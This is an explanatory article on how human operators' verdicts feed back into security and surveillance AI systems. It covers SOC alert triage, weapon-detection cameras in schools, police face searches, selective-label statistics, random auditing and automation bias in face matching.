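# Human feedback loops in security and surveillance AI systems

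## How human verdicts feed back into security and surveillance systems

In a human feedback loop, people judge the alerts that a security or surveillance system raises, and their judgements change how the system behaves afterwards. These systems include software that monitors a company's network for intruders, face-recognition tools that compare a suspect's picture with police photographs, and cameras that scan school corridors for guns. They tend to raise many more alerts than there are dangers, so organisations employ people to sort the alerts. Engineers can then use the recorded decisions to move thresholds, write exceptions into detection rules, retrain models or revise the instructions that AI agents follow.

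An *event* is one thing a security or surveillance system examines, such as a login, a face or a bag. The system gives each event a *score*, which is higher the more suspicious the event looks or the more closely a face matches, and compares the score with a *threshold*. An event that scores above the threshold becomes an *alert* and goes to an *operator*, who may be a security analyst, a control-room guard or a police officer running a face search. The operator records a *verdict*, usually to confirm or dismiss the alert. The *outcome* is what later turns out to have been true, as far as anyone finds out. Systems built from hand-written rules often have no graded score. An event either matches a rule or doesn't, and editing the rule changes which events become alerts, as moving the threshold does in a system with scores.

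### A running example

A hypothetical system examines 100,000 events a day, of which 50 are real threats. The *base rate*, the share of all events that are real threats, is 0.05%. The system flags 45 of the threats and 1,000 harmless events. Its *recall*, the share of real threats that it flags, is 90%. Its *precision*, the share of alerts that are real threats, is 45 out of 1,045, or 4.3%. Operators review every alert. They confirm 36 of the 45 real threats, dismiss the other nine, and wrongly confirm 20 of the harmless events.

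| | Operator confirms | Operator dismisses | No alert, no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 36 | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless events | 20 | 980 | 98,950 | 99,950 |
| Total | 56 | 989 | 98,955 | 100,000 |

A real security team has only the bottom row of this table: 56 confirmations, 989 dismissals and a very large number of events that nobody looked at. The team would like to know what is in the two rows above.

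The low precision does not mean that the detector is bad. It wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events, but there are 1,999 harmless events for every threat, and 1% of a very large number swamps 90% of a small one. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the system flags. Halving it in the example, to 500 false alarms a day, would raise precision only to 8.3%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the subject. It credits Axelsson with formalising this obstacle and counts it among the main causes of analysts' fatigue two decades later. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reviews an organisation's cybersecurity alerts.

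Real queues can be far worse than the invented one. The survey cites *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, which analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. This figure is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to the example's 4.3% precision, not its 0.05% base rate. The precision in the example is about 430 times higher. For the same detector to have a precision of 0.01%, the base rate would have to fall to roughly one threat in 900,000 events. Operators working through 1,045 alerts a day would then see a real threat about every ten days.

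The comparison is rough because the two figures count different things. In the example, each threat is one event and raises at most one alert. In the Illinois data, a single break-in through a misconfigured database set off about 1,100 alerts, and the four-year period contained only 11 true attacks. The definition of an attack matters even more. Yang and colleagues reserve the term "true attack" for a successful compromise. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, so a SOC that counted attempts as threats would report a precision above a quarter on the same alerts. A further 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, where the rule matched the activity it was written to detect but the organisation had a legitimate reason for that activity. These figures come from one research network that is unusually open to outsiders, and the researchers do not expect them to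 generalise to every SOC.

Benign triggers also make a dismissal harder to interpret. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attribute most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. An analyst who closes such an alert means that it isn't a problem in this case, not that the rule is faulty. An engineer who assumes the pattern is always harmless may switch off a detection that worked.

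Physical screening also has low base rates. School officials in Baltimore City told councillors that walk-through scanners in 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on roughly 30% of them, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for laptops, cans and similar items. The scanners found no weapon in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the hearing. Precision is therefore close to zero, but recall is unknown because the count would not include a weapon that passed through without an alert.

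### Oversight and feedback

Human oversight succeeds when operators correctly dismiss the 980 harmless alerts, but it corrects only those individual decisions. Unless someone uses the dismissals as feedback to change the system's later decisions, tomorrow's queue will contain another thousand or so harmless alerts, and the operators will have to dismiss those too.

Legal and regulatory writing mostly concerns oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper concentrates on the moment before an output takes effect. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single,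 particular algorithmic decision". They adopt this definition because regulators tend to think in those terms, but criticise it for leaving out the many other ways people shape such systems.

In the regulators' sense, a guard who can stop a wrongful search is "in the loop" even if the guard's decision is forgotten a minute later. But a feedback loop exists only if the verdict reaches a person or software that can change the system, and that change is then made. The EDPS warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. It also does not ensure that the process improves, which can be checked by tracing what happens to a verdict after it is given.

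### Where a verdict goes

In a security operations centre (SOC), an analyst's verdict can take a very short path back to the detection system. A first-line analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to a colleague for investigation, and in some teams the analyst who dismisses an alert may also rewrite the rule that raised it. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 people at nine organisations. All had the authority to develop or change network detection rules, so feedback ought to work for them if it works anywhere. One analyst interviewed described a first line that cuts 300 alerts to five before the second line sees any.

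Human feedback on detection rules mostly corrects false positives rather than missed attacks. Vermeer and colleagues found that feedback from detection to rule-writing is "very limited" and often occurs only when a rule floods the team with false positives. All 17 interviewees judged a rule by how many alerts it triggers and 16 by its false positives, while only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Analysts notice a flood of alerts immediately, whereas a missed attack produces no ticket. For example, one vendor's rule against an outdated file-sharing protocol overwhelmed a security operations center (SOC) as soon as it went live, because many companies still used the protocol legitimately. Many SOCs also buy rule collections from vendors, whose updates overwrite any local edits. Their only practical response to a bad vendor rule is to switch it off, which changes what that SOC sees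 but not necessarily the vendor's rule.

When false-alarm judgements do reach the detection rules, they seem to stay there. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of edits to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions, which stop a rule from alerting in certain circumstances, 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. These edits are several steps removed from any one analyst's work, but they are direct evidence that false-alarm judgements become lasting changes.

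Police face searches work differently. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government factsheet, describes the process for searching the Police National Database. Forces run more than 25,000 of these searches a month. Software compares an image, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with photographs taken on arrest and returns possible matches. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it along with the other evidence. Two people therefore check a match before anyone acts on it, which is a fair amount of oversight.

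The factsheet does not describe any way for either person's verdict to reach the algorithm's maker. Testing by the National Physical Laboratory, rather than these verdicts, led the Home Office to seek a replacement. The tests showed that in limited circumstances the algorithm was more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups. The Home Office then bought a new algorithm, had the laboratory test it too, and planned operational trials for early 2026. The tests of the old algorithm also showed that it found the right person in 99% of searches when that person was in the database. Operators' verdicts could not have provided this figure, because operators see only the returned faces and cannot tell whether the search missed the right person in the database.

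An alert from a weapon-detecting camera can pass through a company, a school and a police force. On 20 October 2025, a camera system made by Omnilert flagged a student holding a bag of chips at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The company told reporters that it verified the image and forwarded it to the school system within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06, according to the timeline in The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*. At 7:17 the principal, who had opened the alert on a phone, reported it to the school's police officer. Police arrived at 7:23 and approached the student with guns drawn.

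The right verdict existed within two minutes, but it failed even as oversight because it did not reach the person about to act. Maryland's inspector general for education reported that zooming in on the image could make a user overlook the cancellation message, and that the principal noticed it only afterwards. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer for four students who are suing says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation.

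Omnilert told CBS News that staff had marked the event as resolved and that its own involvement "concluded at that point". It later told WMAR-2 News that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, since missing a real gun is the worst possible result. On that view, a cancellation is part of normal operation and requires no fix. The inspector general's recommendations, as The Baltimore Banner reports them, concern staff training, the number of people who receive alerts and the use of the company's app. The district also carried out what it called retraining, for administrators and police. Omnilert may still use cancellations to improve its detector, but the public account of this much-investigated false alarm includes no such step.

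Some vendors, such as ZeroEyes, have their own analysts confirm each detection before alerting schools or police. Having the reviewers and the model's developers in the same company makes feedback easier to arrange, but engineers still have to collect the verdicts and use them, and the verdicts have to be right. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes analysts let through a detection that mistook a clarinet for a gun, sending a Florida middle school into lockdown.

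### Verdicts, actions and outcomes

The Kenwood alert, triggered by a bag of chips, produced three conflicting signals that an engineer might treat as feedback. Safety staff cancelled the alert, which was a stated verdict. Police then went to the school, an action that software could record as a verdict. The outcome was that officers searched the student and found no weapon. A system that treated every police dispatch as confirmation would have stored the bag of chips as an example of a gun.

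Actions are a tempting source of feedback because collecting them takes no extra work, since tickets close and patrols leave anyway. But their meaning is much less certain than that of a stated verdict. An analyst may close a ticket because the activity was harmless, because another ticket covers it or because the shift is ending. Some actions involve no person at all. At the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, a router has blocked some suspicious addresses automatically since 2020, and treating those blocks as confirmations would record the system's own output as human feedback. The inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County required a call to the police has a similar weakness as a measure of precision, because it counts the alerts that required a call rather than those that correctly detected a gun.

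Outcomes are the best evidence of whether a verdict was right, but they arrive late and unevenly. In the Illinois data, investigation after an attack took 53 days on average. Verdicts also affect which outcomes a team learns about. In the running example, somebody will investigate the 56 confirmations and should find most of the 20 mistakes among them. Hardly anyone will reopen the 989 dismissals, so the nine threats among them will surface only if they do visible damage. A team that relies on outcomes to correct its record will therefore mostly correct its false alarms.

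### The faults a loop can inherit

The most obvious fault is that some verdicts are wrong. Of the 56 confirmations in the example, only 36 (64%) are right, so an engineer who collected them as real threats would have a set in which more than a third were harmless. Only nine of the 989 dismissals are wrong, but those nine are a fifth of all the threats that reached an operator. A single accuracy figure doesn't show either problem. The operators judge 97.2% of the alerts correctly, and an operator who dismissed every alert unread would still be correct on 95.7%.

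Some verdicts also repeat the system's own output. Operators see a score or a highlighted object before they decide, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion or lack of an alert without enough checking, can lead them to adopt the system's answer. Suppose that 15 of the 20 wrong confirmations happened this way. The record would still contain 56 confirmations, with nothing to distinguish those 15 from the ones operators had reached independently. Retraining on them would reinforce the detector's own mistakes as if they were human judgments. This is *system-shaped feedback*, meaning verdicts whose content or coverage depends on what the system showed, hid, ranked or suggested. Even operators who judged perfectly could not fix the coverage, because all 1,045 verdicts would still concern events that the system had picked out.

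Some alerts and threats never receive a verdict. The example assumes that operators review every alert, but many teams do not, and Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" for the alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Those alerts can still be counted, unlike the five threats that never raised an alert. A manager who assumed that the confirmed threats were the only threats would calculate the detector's recall as 100%, because every confirmed threat had raised an alert. The detector's actual recall is 90%, and detector and operators together catch 36 of 50 threats, or 72%.

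Investigators sometimes learn from other sources about threats that a system missed. Yang and colleagues compared alerts with forensic reports and found that network alerts could not have detected four of the 11 true attacks. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate and then himself while an Omnilert system was running. The company confirmed to Undark, in *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), that he had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the detection software. The system raised no alert for staff to confirm or dismiss, so a file of that morning's verdicts would not include the shooting.

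## Choosing which cases people review

In the running example, operators review every event that the system flags and give 1,045 verdicts a day. A team can use those verdicts to estimate precision, subject to the operators' mistakes, but not recall, because some of the 98,955 events that nobody examined may be threats. Without assumptions about those events, the team knows only that the system missed between 0 and 98,955 threats, so recall could be anywhere from 0.05% to 100%.

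Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is the recorded answer for a case. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as a leading example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so court records contain no such outcome for anyone the judge detained. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the problem to *verification bias*, which Begg and Greenes described for medical tests in 1983. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they chose to send for a definitive test.

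An alert queue is an unusually pure case of selective labeling, because a fixed rule decides which cases people see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this rule: the decision-maker computes a score f(x) for each case x and observes the true label y only if f(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold.

Missing outcomes matter more for some questions than for others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Its records showed repayments only for loans that human officers had approved. When an algorithm would have refused one of those loans, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but there was no outcome to check when the algorithm would have approved an applicant the officers had turned down.

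The same asymmetry applies to detectors. An engineer who wants to raise the threshold can check which threats the team would miss, because every event that would be dropped is already an alert with a verdict. But if a new model flags 300 events that the old one did not, anywhere from zero to 300 of them could be threats, and further verdicts on the old model's alerts will not narrow that range.

Statistically correcting the existing verdicts won't close the gap either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. Every kind of case must have some chance of review, and among cases that look the same in the records, the choice of which to review must be unrelated to the correct verdict. A threshold breaks the first condition because events below it are never reviewed. This helps explain why, as *Learning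 under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns, standard corrections often fail even when the records contain all the relevant information.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' own remedy, contraction, relies on differences between decision-makers. Some judges release more people than others, so the most lenient judge's records show what happened to defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. A queue with a single threshold doesn't have this variation. However, an analyst can spend time checking the log of a login that raised no alert and recover the missing label, whereas nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Staff at a school entrance have little time for such checks, because they have to decide whether to search a bag before its owner walks off.

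### Four ways to spend reviewing time

A team can spend all its review time on alerts or reserve some for events that raised none. It can pick those events uniformly at random or give higher-scoring events a better chance of being picked. Or it can use *active learning*, in which software selects the cases whose labels should improve the model most, commonly those the model is least certain about.

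| Method | Extra reviews a day in the example | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | None | Precision | Recall |
| Uniform random audit | 1,000 | Missed threats of every kind, and so recall | Either figure precisely, when threats are this rare |
| Random audit weighted by score | 500 | Missed threats in the range of scores it covers | Threats that had no chance of selection |
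| Active learning | 500 | How the model performs on the selected cases | Precision or recall across all events |

The argument for reviewing only alerts is that they contain most of the threats. One alert in 23 is a real threat, compared with one in about 20,000 unflagged events, so an analyst who reviews unflagged events instead will almost certainly catch fewer threats that day. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains that catching fraud conflicts with training the model because investigating a case is also how the investigator labels it. The same hour of work has to serve both purposes, and the best case for one is often a poor case for the other.

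*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, a 2025 analysis of insurance claims, shows that always investigating the claims rated most likely to be fraudulent can lead to inconsistent learning, meaning that the model's estimates may never converge on the true values, however many claims investigators examine. If the model wrongly rates one type of claim as safe, investigators won't review those claims, and the model won't get the data it needs to correct the error.

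### Auditing at random

An *audit sample* is a set of events chosen for review by a known random rule, including events that raised no alert. The simplest rule gives every unflagged event the same chance of selection. If the team in the example reviews 1,000 of the 98,955 unflagged events each day, its workload nearly doubles, and each of the five missed threats has about a 1% chance of being selected. The audit will therefore find a threat on about one day in 20.

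On the other 19 days it finds nothing, but the system could still be missing many threats. If a share p of the unflagged events are threats, the chance that n random events include none is roughly (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With n = 1,000, the team can say with 95% confidence that threats make up less than about 0.3% of unflagged events. With 98,955 unflagged events a day, that limit is nearly 300 missed threats a day, which would mean a recall of 13%.

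Pooling audits over a month can tighten the bound. If 30 days of audits found no threats, the bound would fall to 0.01%, or about ten missed threats a day, which would put recall at 82% or better. In roughly four months out of five, however, the audits will find at least one threat. Each threat found represents about 99 missed threats, so one find in a month gives an estimate of 3.3 missed threats a day and two give 6.6, when the true figure is five. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, and pooling the days assumes that the rate of missed threats is constant all month.

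Auditors' mistakes are a bigger danger than noise. If auditors wrongly confirm 2% of harmless events, as operators in the example do with alerts, a daily audit of 1,000 events would produce 20 false discoveries a day and one real one every 20 days, or about 400 false discoveries for each real one. Scaled up by 99, the false discoveries would suggest that the system misses about 2,000 threats daily. Unflagged events presumably look more innocent than alerts, so the error rate should be lower, but even 0.1% would yield 20 false discoveries for every real one. Somebody therefore has to check each apparent miss carefully before the team counts it. Overlooking real threats does less damage. If auditors recognise only 80% of them, as the operators do, the estimate comes out a fifth too low.

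### Looking harder near the threshold

Missed threats are unlikely to be spread evenly across scores, and many will fall just below the alert threshold. Suppose that each day the 2,000 events just under the threshold contain four of the five missed threats, and the team reviews a random 500 of them. It will find about 30 missed threats in 30 days, with half the effort of the uniform audit.

The team can't simply report 30, because it looked at only a quarter of the band. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each find as one divided by its chance of selection:

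estimated missed threats = Σ (1 ÷ πᵢ)

The sum runs over the threats that the audit found, and πᵢ is the probability that the audit would select event i. Here every π is 500 ÷ 2,000, or one quarter, so each threat found counts as four. The audit found 30, which gives an estimate of 120 missed threats over 30 days, or four a day. The estimate is right on average because each missed threat has a one-in-four chance of being selected and counts as four when it is, so its average contribution is one.

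Concentrating the audit makes the estimate much less variable. With a true figure of five threats a day, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) over 30 days is about 0.6 threats a day for the concentrated audit and about four for the uniform audit.

The audit could not have selected the fifth threat, which scored well below the threshold, and weighting cannot correct for that. The team would calculate recall as 45 out of 49, or 92%, when the true figure is 90%. The error is small only because the example puts a single threat in the unsampled region, and the audit would not reveal it if there were 50 threats there.

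A small uniform sample of the remaining 96,955 events would give the fifth threat a small chance of being found. At 100 reviews a day, the team would find it about once every 2.7 years, and would then count it as 970 threats. A month of samples with no threats could not rule out up to 97 missed threats a day in that region.

A more gradual scheme avoids the sharp cutoff at the bottom of the band. The insurance analysis describes a strategy called "randomized most-likely", which selects claims at random in proportion to their estimated likelihood of fraud, so suspicious claims come up often and the rest still have some chance of review. Weighting works with this scheme too, provided that the software stores each event's chance of selection at the time of the draw. Reconstructing the chances later from a retrained model's scores will produce the wrong weights. To divide the budget when some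 reviews cost more than others, *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking the possible reviews by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost.

The same formula applies to dismissed alerts, where missed threats are most concentrated. Nine of the 989 dismissals in the example are real threats, a rate about 180 times that among unflagged events. Rechecking a random tenth of the dismissals would take 99 reviews a day and find about nine threats every ten days, each counted as ten. Without such a check, the team wouldn't know that the system had flagged 45 threats, because its operators confirmed only 36.

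Analysts also find threats by following hunches, and they should. But the probability that a hunch will lead them to review a given case is unknown, so a threat found that way adds one to the total and can't be used to estimate how many threats are in the unreviewed cases.

### Letting the model choose

Active learning can resemble the weighted audit, because the events on which a model is least certain often lie near the threshold. The two differ in how they select events. Suppose the software sends analysts the 500 most uncertain events every day. Their verdicts may be very useful for retraining, since they help locate the boundary between threats and harmless events. But the other 1,500 events in the band had no chance of being selected, so the team has no basis for estimating how many threats remain among them.

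A second weakness is that the model's uncertainty depends on what it has learned. The model may confidently give a low score to a new kind of attack that resembles ordinary traffic, and then active learning will not select it for review, just as the threshold did not.

There is also little evidence from working security teams. Ndichu and colleagues list a 2022 system by Kim and Dán that requests analysts' feedback on the alerts most critical to its decisions. It reportedly tripled label efficiency, roughly how much the system learns from each verdict, but only in a simulated stream of alerts.

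### What happened in a customs simulation

Customs offices face the same choice on a large scale, and some have records that most security teams lack. *Take a Chance* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used import declarations from three African countries whose officers had inspected nearly everything, so the records showed which consignments were fraudulent, including those a more selective system would have let through. The researchers could replay several years of trade, hide the results of any inspection that a given strategy would not have made, and see how well the strategy performed.

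Each simulation began with a month of training data and a 100% inspection rate. The rate then fell by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%. Each week the model chose which goods to inspect, and only those inspections added to its training data. One strategy used every inspection on the most suspicious goods. The mixed strategy used 90% of inspections that way and reserved 10% for exploration, or 1% of all goods once the inspection rate reached 10%. The simplest form of exploration selected goods at random from those the model had not already picked.

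The researchers scored each strategy by the extra tax it collected, as a share of the most that anyone could have collected by inspecting 10% of goods. These are the averages over the final 13 weeks:

| | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 0.42 million | 1.93 million | 4.17 million |
| Period | 2013–16 | 2013–17 | 2015–19 |
| Share that were fraudulent | 1.64% | 4.12% | 8.16% |
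| Most suspicious goods only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| With 10% of inspections random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |

In countries M and N, giving up a tenth of the targeted inspections did no harm and may have helped slightly. In country T, the purely targeted strategy broke down from time to time, and its performance kept deteriorating as trade changed, even though its training data kept growing. One group of goods, for example, had a different main source country in 2019 than in 2015. The targeted strategy kept inspecting a small group of 1,392 importers, while the mixed strategy reached several times as many. Over five years, the mixed strategy detected more than twice as many frauds and collected about three times the revenue.

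One importer, for example, made 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated system inspected none. Exploration then happened to select one of the importer's declarations, which was fraudulent. The updated model caught later frauds by the same importer that the purely targeted model never found.

More sophisticated exploration added little. Kim and colleagues also tried active-learning methods that favoured uncertain, varied and potentially lucrative goods, with a minimum uncertainty score so that an overconfident model could not rule anything out completely. The best of these methods reached 57.7% in country T, against 56.7% for random selection. A team that also wants to measure recall therefore loses little by selecting at random, and it can use the same sample for both training and auditing. Samples chosen by active learning are harder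 to use for an audit.

The right share to reserve for exploration is much less clear. After 120 weeks, the best share was 1% of inspections in country M and 30% in country T. On a one-year synthetic data set, pure targeting did slightly better, at 30.3% against 29.1%. Exploration seems to help when patterns shift, but a team may not know that they have shifted until it has explored. The simulation replayed a fixed history, so it could not show how smugglers would respond to a new inspection policy.

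Fraud was also more common in these data than threats are in a typical security queue. Exploratory inspections of 41,100 items in country T over five years found about 2,400 frauds, enough for a model to learn a good deal from. In the running example, the same number of random reviews would find about two threats. The customs results support reserving some reviews for exploration, but they don't show that 1% of events would be enough where real threats are that rare.

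### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

People object to random checks because nearly all of them fall on innocent people. About 94% of the goods that exploration selected in country T were clean, and in the running example 499 of the 500 daily reviews near the threshold would concern harmless events. How much this matters depends on what a review involves. An analyst who reads the log of a login intrudes on an employee's privacy, though the employee may never notice. A guard who opens a bag delays and perhaps embarrasses its owner. A uniform draw treats everyone alike, whereas weighting by score makes the audit more efficient but directs the extra checks at people who happen to resemble those the system already suspects.

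The checks also take time, and teams that can't finish their alerts will hesitate to add 500 reviews of events that raised no alert. Asking analysts for fewer verdicts on alerts could free some of that time. Ndichu and colleagues report that DeepCASE, a system that groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once, cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation.

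But without random checks, nobody can count the threats that a system misses in ordinary use. A missed threat may harm someone outside the team, such as a customer whose data an intruder steals. D'Amour makes a similar point about lending, where the lender's loss from a default is visible but the harm to a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly refused is not. A team that looks only at visible errors will tend to tune its system to reduce those.

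Adding random checks can also reduce the number of inspections that honest importers face. In country T, the purely targeted and mixed strategies each inspected 410,949 items, though mostly different ones. Based on the fraud rates that Kim and colleagues report, about 363,000 of the purely targeted inspections fell on clean goods, compared with about 296,000 under the mixed strategy. The random checks improved the targeting enough that honest importers faced fewer inspections overall. This did not happen in country N, where targeting already worked well.

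The reply is much weaker where threats are extremely rare and each check is a physical search. The scanners in Baltimore City's high schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 9,800 raise no alert. If staff searched a random 1% of those by hand, they would carry out 98 searches a day, or about 17,600 in a 180-day school year. If they found no weapons, the schools could conclude, by the rule of three, only that the scanners missed fewer than about two weapons a morning. Few parents would find that reassuring. Seeded cases, meaning tests with a known answer that someone places in the ordinary flow, would measure the scanners' recall with far less intrusion on students, but only for the kinds of weapon that the testers thought to include.

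## How a system's suggestion changes the operator's verdict

An audit can send operators events that the system ignored, but their verdicts may still depend on the system. Even without a score or a highlighted object on the screen, an alert implies that something is wrong, and the lack of one implies that nothing is. Automation bias can therefore lead a guard to treat a laptop as a weapon because the scanner highlighted it (an error of *commission*) or to overlook a gun because the scanner raised no alert (an error of *omission*).

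### Bias, reliance and distrust

Operators are often right to follow a system's suggestion. If a face-matching system is right 98% of the time and its operator 75% of the time, the operator should usually accept its answer on a pair that is hard to call. This is justified reliance, and it becomes automation bias when the operator gives the suggestion more weight than the system's record warrants. The difference matters a great deal to the person whose face is under review but less to an engineer who wants feedback, because a copied verdict adds no information to the system's output, even when the system is excellent. The *deference rate*, the share of cases in which the operator records the machine's answer without judging the case, therefore includes both justified reliance and automation bias.

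A suggestion can also sway operators who judge the case themselves. One cause is *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. An analyst who has just seen a risk score of 90 may find an ambiguous log more suspicious than one who has seen a score of 40, even though both read it carefully.

The opposite fault is to ignore a system that often raises false alarms. Operators in the running example see 22 harmless alerts for every real threat, and after a few weeks they may start closing alerts unread. Researchers who study automation call over-reliance *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*, and the same operator can do both.

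High agreement between people and machines doesn't prove automation bias. The EDPS describes a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but the officers could have reached the same conclusions without the tool. Selten and colleagues found in 2023 that police officers followed a system's advice when it matched their prior judgement. To show that a suggestion changed a verdict, a researcher has to vary the suggestion while keeping the case the same.

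### Experiments with faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a suggested answer changes people's judgments of faces, using 376 volunteers and a paper questionnaire. The volunteers looked at 12 pairs of faces and rated, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that each pair showed one person or two. One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer in one group and to a human in the other. Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers in these two groups and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were no more accurate than chance and deserved no weight.

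The researchers dropped 33 volunteers who misjudged pairs of celebrities, and analysed the other 343:

| | No label | Label "same person" | Label "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly matched two different people | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Correctly matched two pictures of one person | 70% | 72% | 66% |

In the first row, the label "same person" led to more false matches, which resemble errors of commission. In the second row, people missed more true matches when the label was "different people", which resembles errors of omission.

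There are two ways a label could have this effect. It might distract people from the faces, or it might change how much resemblance they require before they declare a match. *Signal detection theory*, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each pair of faces produces an inner sense of similarity, and that the viewer answers "same" when this exceeds a personal cut-off, called the *criterion*. From the hit rate H (true matches accepted) and the false-alarm rate F (false matches accepted), researchers calculate:

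sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches, and a higher criterion means that the person is more reluctant to declare a match. In the experiment, sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", and the confidence intervals overlapped. The criterion rose from 0.05 with "same person" to 0.27 with "different people", and those intervals did not overlap. The labels seem to have changed how readily people declared a match without changing how well they could tell matches from non-matches, although the data can't exclude a small loss of sensitivity. Telling operators to look harder would therefore not address the main problem, which is the shift in criterion.

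The volunteers reacted the same way to labels from a computer and labels from a human, although they said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces more than a computer's. This suggests that automation bias may partly be a reaction to any earlier verdict, not only a machine's. It also weakens the case for a second reviewer who can see what the first one decided, as an investigating officer can after a police face search.

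Other experiments found similar effects. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious system that was correct on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on 20%. Correct labels raised people's accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the system's answer affected people more when masks made the faces harder to compare.

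### Working with a system that is usually right

Volunteers in these studies had good reason to ignore the labels, whereas real face-matching systems are often more accurate than their users. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with a more realistic system. Members of the British public judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the line "Computer says" followed by "same" or "different". The answers came from a real neural network that had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed some of them to create errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed answers for the pairs about which the network was least certain. Control groups, who received no help in the second half, did not improve.

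| System's accuracy alone | What participants knew about it | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Its accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Its accuracy, and a similarity score for each pair | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | That it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5%, with errors on pairs people find easy | Its accuracy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
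| 90.5%, with errors on pairs people find hard | Its accuracy | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | Its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | That it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |

A good system helped people, but in every case people using it did worse than the system alone. In the first row, participants got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got two wrong. Even if participants repeated both of the system's errors, they overruled it on at least 12 pairs where it was right, so most of their mistakes came from relying on it too little.

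They also failed at catching the machine's mistakes, which is usually why organisations keep a person in the loop. In the first experiment, accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs fell by about 5 percentage points for true matches and 15 for non-matches, though only four pairs were involved. In the fifth experiment, one version of the system erred only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people judge correctly when alone. Accuracy on those pairs still fell when the wrong label appeared, and people and the system together still did worse than the system alone.

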